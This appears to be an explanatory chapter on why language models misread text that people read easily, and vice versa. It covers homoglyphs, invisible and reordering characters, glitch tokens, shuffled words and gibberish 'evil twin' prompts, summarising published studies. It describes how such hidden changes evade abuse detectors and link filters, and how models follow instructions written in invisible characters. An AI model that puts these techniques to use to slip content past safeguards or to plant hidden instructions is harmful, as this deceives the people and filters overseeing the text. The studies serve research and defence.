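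## Text that looks the same to a reader and different to a model

A text-recognition program starts from a picture of the page, as a person does. A language model that answers typed questions receives only tokens, which a separate program called a tokeniser makes from the stored text. Two texts can therefore look identical on a screen but reach the model as different tokens.

### From letters to tokens

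The Unicode standard gives every letter, digit and symbol its own number, and computers usually store these numbers in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes for each. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same on most screens, but UTF-8 stores the first as one byte (61 in hexadecimal) and the second as two (D0 B0).

Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and joins neighbouring pairs according to a fixed list of rules. Developers make the list by repeatedly joining the most common pair in a large collection of text. The tokeniser of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, joins "a" and "d" into "ad", and then "b" and "ad" into "bad". If the middle letter is the Cyrillic letter that looks like "a", neither rule applies. The tokeniser joins the bytes D0 and B0 into a token for the Cyrillic letter and leaves "b" and "d" as separate tokens.

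| Word on the screen | Stored bytes | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" with a Latin "a" | 62 61 64 | bad |
| "bad" with a Cyrillic "а" | 62 D0 B0 64 | b, а, d |

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. Training adjusted the embedding for "bad" every time the word occurred. The Cyrillic version has three embeddings, and that combination may never have occurred in training.

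### Four hidden changes

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four ways of changing stored text while leaving its appearance the same or nearly so.

| Hidden change | Example of what the attacker stores | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | "fo", a space of zero width, "ol" | "fool" |
| Look-alike letter | "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а" | "paypal" |
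| Reordering code | A code that reverses the display order, then "4321" | "1234" |
| Deletion code | "fo", an extra letter, a backspace, "ol" | "fool" |

Each of these could change a system's output. Google Translate turned the altered "paypal" into the Russian word for "father". A translation program gave the account number for a money transfer as 4321 instead of 1234. A detector of abusive comments rated "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic, but 8.2% after the researchers added letters and backspaces.

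Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services. Between them, the systems translated sentences, detected abuse, judged whether one sentence contradicted another, found names and recognised emotions. The researchers searched for the most harmful changes using only the systems' outputs, comparing 32 candidates over up to ten rounds. They report that one change could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, and that three could make most of the systems useless.

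With five changes, the researchers could make the model that compared sentences give an answer of their choice up to 80.0% of the time. The expected rate with no changes was about 33%, because one of the model's three possible answers was already correct. The name finder gave a chosen label in up to 90.2% of cases, but the researchers counted a success if even one token in its output had that label.

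The search picked the most damaging places for the changes, and one change could involve several characters (ten for a reordering, two for a deletion), so these results do not show the damage from a single stray character. Invisible characters had no effect on the name finder, the emotion classifier or IBM's abuse detector. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenisers probably ignored them.

Text altered to mislead Google's translator also lowered the quality of Microsoft's translations, and vice versa. This is less surprising than it would be for images, because any system that works from character codes receives the same unusual codes. Search engines have the same weakness. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but none when the query contained 250 invisible characters. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, reports similar attacks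 on both Google and Bing.

Criminals had used the trick before researchers studied its effect on language software. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), a security company found in 2018 that attackers were putting zero-width characters in malicious links to get them past Microsoft's filters.

Boucher and colleagues did not test human readers. They had little need to for invisible characters, because nobody can distinguish two texts that produce exactly the same pixels. But whether the pixels are the same depends on the software. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Only 130 had no visible effect in any of them, and according to the paper, some of these might be visible elsewhere. How similar look-alike letters appear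 also depends on the font.

### Removing the changes

Software can remove many of these changes before the text reaches a model. It can delete invisible characters, carry out the backspaces, and put the characters in the order a screen would show them. But deleting every invisible character damages some ordinary text. Persian uses one inside words to keep letters from joining, and some emoji are made of several symbols joined by another invisible character.

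Look-alike letters are harder to remove. *Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode treats some differently coded characters as equivalent and defines procedures for converting them to a standard form. A program can use these procedures to encode "é" the same way whether it was stored as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The Latin and Cyrillic "a" are not equivalent because they are different letters. Replacing every Cyrillic "а" with a Latin one would corrupt ordinary Russian. A program would have to look for words that mix alphabets, and even these can be legitimate.

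Boucher and colleagues also tried a more general solution, in which they drew the text as an image, had Tesseract read it, and gave the result to the translation model. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, by 6.2% on unaltered text. Tesseract sometimes misread normal text and misread look-alikes more often.

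Song and Shmatikov fooled Tesseract with faint changes to printed words. An attacker who submits only characters can't make such changes, because the defender turns the characters into an image. Reading the text from that image therefore brings the system's input much closer to what a person sees, without exposing the system to every attack on images.

### Invisible characters and current models

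More recent language models can often interpret text with hidden changes. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, put invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark in school mathematics problems. They wanted to make it harder to cheat in online exams by copying questions into a language model. With one invisible character after each letter, "the" becomes six tokens.

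| Invisible characters after each visible one | Qwen3-30B, correct answers | DeepSeek-Reasoner, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

Zhuo and colleagues then tested whether the models failed because the words were broken up or because of the extra characters. They gave the models clean problems with every character as its own token, which broke up the words but added nothing to them. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0%, compared with 95.6% normally, while the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Larger models can therefore read words letter by letter fairly well, and the extra characters cause most of the drop in accuracy.

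Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the text contained the same invisible character throughout, but only about 2% when the characters were chosen at random from a set of 256. Telling the model to remove the extra characters also helped. When there was one invisible character after each letter and the model answered without first working through the problem at length, this instruction raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%. Accuracy reached 78.8% when the prompt also included an example of the cleaning. The text evidently still contained enough information for the model to solve many of the problems it had failed without help.

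In another test, the added characters were visible. Asterisks did about as much damage as the 256 different invisible characters, although a patient person could read "t\*h\*e". Adding one letter "A" after each character reduced accuracy to 3.2%, which was lower than when two were added. Zhuo and colleagues found that the tokeniser was joining the added letter to its neighbours. When they forced it to keep every character separate, the anomaly disappeared.

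Look-alike characters still cause errors. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test of a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, an older language model. The detector caught every unaltered sample, but only 59% after look-alikes replaced 20% of the characters. Replacing 30% did not reduce detection further. The paper suggests that the replacements turned common tokens into rare or unknown ones. "Rare" is the better explanation, because RoBERTa's tokeniser works from bytes and can represent any character.

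*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that newer chatbots often recognise a look-alike character and restore the original. However, most could not identify one version of the digit "7" that the paper describes as easy for people to read. The method selects characters that models fail to recognise, so the results don't show how often such failures occur.

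### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

A model can also fail on text that nobody has altered. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave oddly. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. When asked to repeat one of these tokens, the models wrote something else, broke off or evaded the request, and some replies were insulting. OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023.

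A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins' post asked ChatGPT "What is 龍喚士?" and it asked for more information. When told to repeat the question, ChatGPT wrote "What is?", leaving out the name. The commenter could also reproduce the wrong words and early endings, but not the insults.

Other commenters worked out where " SolidGoldMagikarp" probably came from. It is the name of a Reddit user who belonged to a forum where people count upwards together, one number per comment. The most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. If their names appeared often in the text used to make the tokeniser, byte-pair encoding would have given them their own tokens. If the developers then removed the forum from the text used to train the model, those tokens would have appeared rarely or never in training. OpenAI has not confirmed this. ChatGPT sometimes treated the names as numbers, which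 suggests that some of them appeared a few times in its training text in connection with counting.

Training explains why rare tokens cause trouble. In most models, training improves a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. An embedding that receives no other change then becomes

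e_n = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ e₀

after n steps, where e₀ is its random starting value, η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.00001, to take an invented value, the embedding shrinks to about 0.7% of its original length after 500,000 steps. The model has learned nothing about the token's meaning or spelling. It also learns not to write the token, because it never occurs as the correct next token in training.

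Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched systematically for under-trained tokens. For most models, they looked for unusually small input embeddings. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, they looked for tokens whose embeddings resembled those of tokens known to be unused. They took the most suspicious 2% and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

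Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data are public. The tokens with suspicious embeddings occurred rarely in those data. They also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were among the 2% with the most suspicious embeddings.

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The best evidence of their cause comes from models that share a tokeniser. Land and Bartolo tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens for each row below.

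| Tokeniser | Model | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo v1.7 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX used the same data for its tokeniser and model. Phi-2, GPT-J and OLMo reused another model's tokeniser but were trained on different data, and they had many more under-trained tokens. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in size and training method, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

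Byte-pair encoding can create such tokens even from a single file. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to one document that repeated a nonsense Latin phrase to show how long a variable's name could be. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser has a token for " TheNitromeFan", another Reddit name, and one for " TheNitrome", which hardly ever appears without "Fan" after it.

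### The same letters as other tokens

A wider test of recent models found many more faulty tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, by having them repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of the tokens failed at least one task. In one example, a model described "fort awesome" as a library of icons but "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

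Spelling and counting letters are difficult for models that don't receive letters, so the repetition task is the better comparison with the earlier search. Llama-3.1-8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 9% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo had confirmed only 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size, but they tested only the most suspicious tokens and used a strict threshold. Tang and colleagues tested every token and required an exact copy, so a missing space or a fragment that the model completed into a word could count as a failure. Many of the tokens that failed their test may be hard to copy exactly without being under-trained.

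Tang and colleagues then looked for other tokens that spelled the same string as each faulty token, and gave the model those instead. This repaired 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average, and 82.2% of those that had failed the repetition task. The model could still use the original tokens in its answer, so the main obstacle was reading them rather than writing them.

However, the choice of replacement mattered. The researchers compared up to eight replacements for each token and kept one only if it passed several tests. Simply undoing the tokeniser's last join repaired 38% to 44% of cases in the three models where they tried it.

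A model can also fail on a familiar word when the tokeniser splits it in an unfamiliar way. Tang and colleagues deleted the rule that produced the faulty token "rastructure". The tokeniser also needed that rule for "Infrastructure", so it split the word into three tokens, and Qwen3.8 failed the test on it. When they deleted the rules for all faulty tokens, Qwen3.8 began to fail on 6.5% of its normal tokens and Llama on 9.7%. Zhuo and colleagues found much smaller losses from broken-up words in large models, but they used mathematics problems, where context helps a model recognise each word, while Tang and colleagues used isolated strings.

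There is little evidence about the leading commercial models. Tang and colleagues cite a user's report of endless repetition in GPT-6 and a post about Claude Opus 5, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*. But the post is about the unfinished prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Its writer thinks Claude was completing the prompt, and the words are too common for their tokens to be under-trained.

### A different input or a misreading

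A person and GoogLeNet both receive the pixels of the altered panda picture but respond differently to the tiny changes. With hidden changes to text, a person sees the displayed text, while the model receives the character codes. A Cyrillic "а" looks almost the same as a Latin "a", but many letters that look nothing like the Latin "a" have codes at least as close to its code.

Lookalike text can also fool people. In 2000, fraudsters registered a web address that spelled "paypal" with a capital "I" in place of the last letter, and people typed in their passwords. Their browsers correctly treated it as a different address.

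The reordered account number resembles an ultrasonic command, which a microphone turns into clear speech before it reaches the recogniser. The translation program received "4321" and translated it correctly. But the stored text contains the code that reverses the digits, while the recogniser receives no evidence that the speech began as ultrasound. A program that followed Unicode's published rules would arrive at the number the reader sees.

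Look-alikes and scattered invisible characters give the model more opportunities to misread text. A person told that a word consists of "b", a Cyrillic "а" and "d" would soon work out that it says "bad". Models that fail to do so have enough information but don't use it well. The asterisks support this, since they are present for both the reader and the model. In these cases, the different input shows that the model is too sensitive.

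Models can act on text that people can't see, so removing it may remove more than noise. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) found that some models followed instructions written entirely in invisible characters, especially when they could use software tools and had been told how to decode the text.

An under-trained token causes errors because the model never learned what it means, not because the text contains a hidden change or the model is too sensitive. The text is exactly what the reader sees, so cleaning it or reading it from an image would produce the same token again. The spelling can still be recovered, unlike the phase that a spectrogram discards, because the tokeniser's vocabulary lists the letters behind every token. Tang and colleagues could therefore repair most of the errors without changing the text or the model.

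## Nonsense text that models treat as meaningful

A language model can give a sensible and confident answer to text that looks like nonsense. This is the reverse of what happens with hidden characters and under-trained tokens, which can make a model fail on text that people read easily. Researchers have produced such nonsense by deleting words from a question, shuffling the words of a sentence, and computing strings of word fragments that nobody would write. If the text really has lost its meaning for people, these are cases of excessive invariance, because the model's output stays the same.

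### A question reduced to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied a program that answers questions by picking out words from a paragraph. One paragraph explained that John Jacob Astor gave Nikola Tesla money to develop a lighting system, and that Tesla spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs instead. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the program gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. After the researchers deleted every word of the question except "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

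They decided which words to delete by measuring how much each one mattered to the program. If f(y | x) is its confidence in answer y to question x, the importance of the word xᵢ is

g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

The researchers deleted an unimportant word, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this for as long as the program's answer stayed the same. This could remove words that a reader needs. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" was the first word deleted. The accompanying passage named the practice grounds of two teams, so a reader could no longer tell which one the question meant, but the program's confidence stayed at about 0.9.

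Feng and colleagues did the same with questions about pictures and with pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model had to classify the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. When the first sentence described a man and woman dancing in the street, the model still predicted "contradiction" after the second was cut to the single word "dancing". The shortest versions averaged 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 for the second sentence of a pair.

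For each task, the researchers took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of online workers and the shortened versions to another.

| Task | People's score, original text | People's score, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pairs, "implies" | 76.4% | 27.7% |
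| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Sentence pairs, "neither" | 55.4% | 52.7% |

The first row shows how much people's answers overlapped with the correct words, and the other rows show the share of correct answers. The models would have scored 100% on the shortened versions, because the researchers stopped deleting words before the model's answer changed.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortened texts contain too little information to support any answer. That is convincing for most of the questions, but people still recognised 60.6% of the contradictions, compared with about 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so some of the remaining words must have helped. For example, if the first sentence describes people dancing and only "sleeping" is left of the second, "contradiction" is a reasonable answer.

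The program that received "did" also had the whole paragraph. A person guessing what someone might ask about that paragraph could well choose the Colorado Springs experiments too. The program's confidence is the strange part, as it was when AlexNet labelled a golden blob "bagel". Feng and colleagues make the same connection with images and explain that training had never taught the models to be less confident about nonsense.

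They then trained the models further to spread their confidence evenly over the possible answers when given a shortened text. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed. The shortest versions of questions about a paragraph grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, but the shortest inputs for the other two tasks grew by less than one word, so the remedy only partly worked.

### Sentences with shuffled words

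In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues trained RoBERTa to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, then shuffled the words within each sentence. In one pair, the second sentence, "There are boats close to bars and restaurants", became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats". RoBERTa still answered that the shuffled first sentence implied the second.

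The researchers shuffled each pair in 100 ways, never leaving a word in its original place. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version.

The second figure is weak evidence, because a program that chose one of the three labels at random for each version would also score almost 100%. Its chance of missing the correct label all 100 times is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Sinha and colleagues also found that RoBERTa labelled more than a third of the shuffled versions correctly for 79.4% of pairs, whereas random guessing would do so for about half. They also found that the models were very confident about shuffled sentences, which a model that was guessing should not be.

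When RoBERTa had labelled the normal pair correctly, it also labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly on average. A model that ignored word order completely would have scored 100%, so RoBERTa used the order to some extent. InferSent, an older type of network, scored 84.2%. Sinha and colleagues found similar results in Chinese.

They then gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in this task, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% correctly. The comparison favours RoBERTa, because the researchers had chosen only shuffled versions that it had labelled correctly. Half of the pairs were ones that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their normal order, and half were ones it had got wrong. Its average over all shuffled versions was 70.7% for the first kind and 38.3% for the second, so on a random sample with the same mixture it would score about

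(70.7% + 38.3%) / 2 = 54.5%

This score lies between the two experts' scores. The comparison is rough because the versions that RoBERTa got right may also have been easier for people. The test doesn't show that RoBERTa interprets randomly shuffled sentences better than people do, and two experts whose scores differ by 20 points can't show how well people do in general.

Training can make a model react to shuffled words. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled sentence pairs, the share of pairs with at least one shuffled version that it labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal pairs did not fall. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would be right for about a third of them, so the remaining successes may not depend on the words. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes training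 models with an extra label, "invalid", for shuffled text, after which they rejected most of it. This was an easier test than that of Nguyen and colleagues, who searched for new fooling images and found that an extra category did not reliably help against them.

### Later models and scrambled text

The models in these two studies were small by current standards, and each had been trained for a single task. Larger language models also tolerate shuffled words. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), researchers shuffled the words of facts that models needed to answer questions, and the models did almost as well as before. The researchers note that powerful models might restore the original order before they answer. If so, the unchanged answer would not be an error, because the model would have worked out the original text.

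Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, tested whether language models could restore sentences after the letters within words were scrambled. GPT-4 restored "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", the start of one sentence, to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". The researchers used recent news so that the models were unlikely to have memorised the sentences. They measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Even when all the letters of every word were in random order, GPT-4 reduced the distance to the original by 95%.

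They also asked questions about the scrambled news. A model might answer some of these without reading the text, so they compared its accuracy with its accuracy when random letters replaced the words:

relative performance = (A_scrambled − A_random) / (A_original − A_random)

A score of 100% means scrambling did no harm, and 0% means the scrambled text was no more useful than random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8%. Scrambling the questions in a mathematics test reduced GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but reduced the older GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

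Cao and colleagues write that fully scrambled text is often hard for people too, but they did not test this on people. They mention that an internet meme started the popular claim that people can easily read words whose first and last letters stay in place, although people can recognise scrambled common words to some extent. Someone with a pencil and enough time could probably restore much of the golf sentence as well, so the clearest difference between people and models may be speed.

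The letters of a word are usually enough to identify it, even in the wrong order. Seven different letters can be arranged in 5,040 ways, but very few of these spell an English word. The letters of "wno" can spell "won", "own" or "now", but only "won" makes sense between a golfer's name and a tournament. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti (2025) proposes this explanation for models that ignore the order of letters inside a word: relatively few English words become identical, and those that do tend to occur in very different contexts.

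People may combine a scrambled word's form and its context differently from models. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that language models rely mainly on the word's form, however badly it is scrambled, while people use the context more when the form is not enough.

Models can even interpret text in which most or all of the content words have been replaced with invented ones. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". Those five words would fit many other sentences equally well, so the model must have got the details from somewhere else, such as the surrounding text. People can do something similar, since any English speaker can tell that somebody did something to a zawk. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas attribute the models' success to structural patterns in the text.

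Calling this pattern matching doesn't settle whether the models use meaning because, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out, the term can cover patterns at any level of abstraction. The paper tests models on tasks resembling invented languages and argues that some of the models' answers are better explained by what makes sense than by which words often occur together.

### Gibberish that replaces a prompt

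In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) computed strings that look like gibberish but make a model respond much as it would to a normal prompt. They call such a string the prompt's "evil twin". Unlike scrambled text, an evil twin doesn't have to contain the original letters. For "Describe the star formation process", they found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

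A language model can answer a prompt in many ways, so the researchers compared the probabilities of whole answers. If P(d) is the probability of answer d after the normal prompt and Q(d) its probability after the gibberish, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(d) × log(P(d) / Q(d))

where the sum covers all possible answers. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose that a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and that the normal prompt gives these answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a string of gibberish gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is

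0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.09

Another string that gives "yes" a probability of only 0.1 has a divergence of about 1.36, so it is a much worse replacement.

Melamed and colleagues had Vicuna, a small open chatbot model, write 100 answers to each normal prompt, because nobody can add up all the possible answers to a prompt. They then looked for a string that made those 100 answers as probable as possible. The search can't change a token slightly, as one can change a pixel or a sound sample, so it uses the gradient to pick promising replacements for each token, tries some of them, and keeps the best.

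The string about stars had a divergence of 4.4 from the original prompt. GPT-4, given the 100 answers and asked to guess the prompt, produced "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. By this measure, the gibberish matched the original prompt more closely than a clear question did.

That doesn't mean the gibberish expressed the request better. The measure depends on the exact wording of the answers, and the normal question may lead Vicuna to begin its explanation differently. The search had also directly optimized this measure, while GPT-4 had only guessed.

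With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the normal prompt is about e^4.4, or 81, times less probable after the gibberish. But the divergence adds up over all the tokens of an answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the average difference in probability would be only about 4.5% per token. The gibberish can therefore lead to much the same explanation, even though the model is unlikely to repeat it word for word.

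### Results on other models

Melamed and colleagues tested 100 strings made for Vicuna on other models and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna itself received the top rating for 71 strings, compared with 75 for Gemini Pro, 62 for GPT-4 and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku, so the strings worked about as well on some other models as on Vicuna.

This test is less exact than the divergence. A general explanation of how stars form could get the top rating, and a model might write one in response to the words "of stars" alone. Melamed and colleagues did not report how the models responded when given only a few keywords from each prompt, which would have shown how much the rest of the gibberish contributed.

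Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted exclamation marks, and then replaced tokens one at a time so that two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, could more easily translate the string back into the original. A problem that began "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each" became a string containing "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collectedthe". The researchers then asked normal questions about these strings and about the shuffled texts as they were before any tokens were replaced.

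| Text given to GPT-4o | Facts about invented things | Simple mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 95% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 61% | 25% |
| Computed string | 88% | 53% |

GPT-4o could not have known the facts beforehand, because another model had made them up. It answered 61% of those questions from the shuffled words alone, so keywords explain much of its success. But it did clearly better with the computed strings, so they must have contained something more than keywords in a random order. The search had not used GPT-4o, so the improvement can't depend on a quirk of Vicuna or Mistral. Five models that the search had not used averaged 54% with shuffled facts and 80% with computed strings.

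Models can also learn from such strings. Duan and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 examples of instructions and good answers, and in one version replaced the instructions with computed strings. Models trained on that version followed normal instructions about as well as models trained on the readable one. The answers stayed in ordinary language and may have taught the models a good deal by themselves. On a broad set of tests, the smallest model scored 54.7% after training with the computed strings, 55.7% with readable instructions and 51.6% with blank instructions. The strings made more difference for the largest model, which scored 74.8%, 76.0% and 63.1% respectively.

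GPT-4o and Claude 3 were the newest commercial models in these two studies, so it is unclear how well the strings would work on models from late 2026.

### Readable words inside the gibberish

Many of the strings make more sense once a reader recognizes the words from other languages. One of Melamed and colleagues' prompts asked for an opinion on problems that could arise from using AI, and its twin contained "Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI". "Hay" is Spanish for "there are", "которы" is most of a Russian word for "which", "vil" is Danish for "will" and "zou" is Dutch for "would". A reader who knows these languages can almost follow it. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". The model's vocabulary covers many languages, so a string can look like gibberish to someone who reads only English.

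The search methods also favoured readable fragments. Duan and colleagues started from the words of the original text. When they started without those words and barred the search from using them, the strings worked much less well. Melamed and colleagues' best method started from GPT-4's guess at the prompt, which gave a closer match than starting from arbitrary tokens for about 90 of 100 prompts.

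Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what the individual tokens do. They computed 208 ten-token strings, each of which made the open model Pythia continue with exactly the same words as a passage from Wikipedia. One string included "parental", "depressive", "teen" and "loss", and the model continued with "parents are going through a divorce".

In 73.2% of the strings, the researchers could remove at least one token without changing the continuation. The search had to fill ten places, so some tokens were probably padding. The last token was almost never removable, and it usually led naturally to the first word of the continuation.

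They then replaced each remaining token in turn with 10,000 others. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that left the continuation unchanged. Others had only a few, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Some replacements changed the continuation in ways a person could predict. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the model wrote that a place was the largest city in Canada instead of Arizona, so it was evidently using the meaning of that word.

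The order of the tokens and the unreadable fragments also matter, even if a few readable words provide most of the topic. Rearranging the tokens generally destroyed the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. Replacing a single token with a marker for an unknown word usually changed the model's behaviour more in the gibberish than in the normal prompts, although Melamed and colleagues had expected that they could replace many of the odd-looking tokens without much effect.

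Rakotonirina and colleagues argue that models process normal text in a similar way. They could delete 61% of the tokens in the Wikipedia passages without changing Pythia's continuation, though the deletions often reduced proper sentences to lists of words, much as a whole question could be reduced to "did". But *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that computed strings and human prompts produce quite different activity inside a model, and suggests that models have developed a separate way of processing unnatural text. The two findings are compatible if different internal activity can produce the same dependence on a few important words.

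### Whether readers could recognise the prompts

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, the four researchers marked the tokens they thought were important in each string. The marked tokens had a median of two substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so the researchers' judgment partly matched the model's behaviour. But they had already seen the continuation, and knowing the answer makes it easier to find signs of it, as with hidden voice commands.

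None of the three teams tested whether outside readers could match a string to its prompt. A forced-choice test would need similar alternatives, because nearly everyone could tell that "aerate soil kar két waysierno" has more to do with soil than with stars. Fewer people would know whether it is a request for two ways to aerate soil or for reasons to do so. If readers could tell, the model's response would hardly be alien. Vicuna's answer to the string about stars seems only partly alien, because a reader can see the topic but probably not the request to describe a process.

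Melamed and colleagues' gibberish prompts are the closest equivalent in text to the metamers that Feather and colleagues made for sounds and images, although the prompts match a model's outputs rather than its internal activity. Unlike most metamers matched to a network's late stages, they keep recognisable words and work on many models. This combination fits the earlier finding that people and other networks tended to recognise the same metamers.

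## Whether the explanations for image errors carry over to sound and text

Two explanations of adversarial images are specific enough to test on other kinds of input. One is that a network adds up many changes, each too small for people to notice. The other is that networks rely on patterns that people don't perceive but that help predict the right answer. Both imply that a perturbation made for one network should often fool others. It usually does with images, but for several years it hardly ever did when attackers altered speech to make a recognizer transcribe a sentence they had chosen.

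### Many tiny changes

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights, x the input and η the perturbation, the output is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The output rises most if the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, it then rises by

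εmn

The limit ε doesn't depend on the number of inputs, n, but the total effect grows with n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and five seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second contains 80,000. With ε at 0.007, as for the panda, and an invented value of 0.01 for m, the output shifts by about 10.5 for the image and 5.6 for the sound. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n and would be about 0.03 for the image and 0.02 for the sound.

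This calculation, which makes a recording nearly as easy to attack as a picture, should count in n only the inputs that affect the decision the attacker wants to change. An image classifier uses the whole picture to choose one label, while DeepSpeech chooses a letter or a blank fifty times a second. Each choice covers 320 new samples, and with n = 320 the shift would be only about 0.02. The right value of n is somewhere between 320 and the number of samples in the whole recording, because the network also uses the sound before and after each slice. To plant a sentence in five seconds of speech, an attacker has to control about 250 of these choices, and a change that helps with one may interfere with those next to it.

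The best evidence for the linearity explanation comes from linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of them. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction given by the model's weights, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such digits easily. Deep networks also failed after a single step of this kind, and their scores changed almost linearly with the size of the step.

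The same reasoning can explain some confident answers to meaningless inputs. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves further from ordinary examples, so a strange input can get a very high score. Goodfellow and colleagues showed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on digits, and it assigned a digit to 98.35% of them with more than 50% confidence. A network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern did this for none of the images.

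This can't fully explain hidden voice commands, however. Sphinx compares sounds with bell curves, which also respond most to inputs close to a stored value. Carlini and colleagues still made it transcribe noise as a command, because very different sounds can produce nearly the same features.

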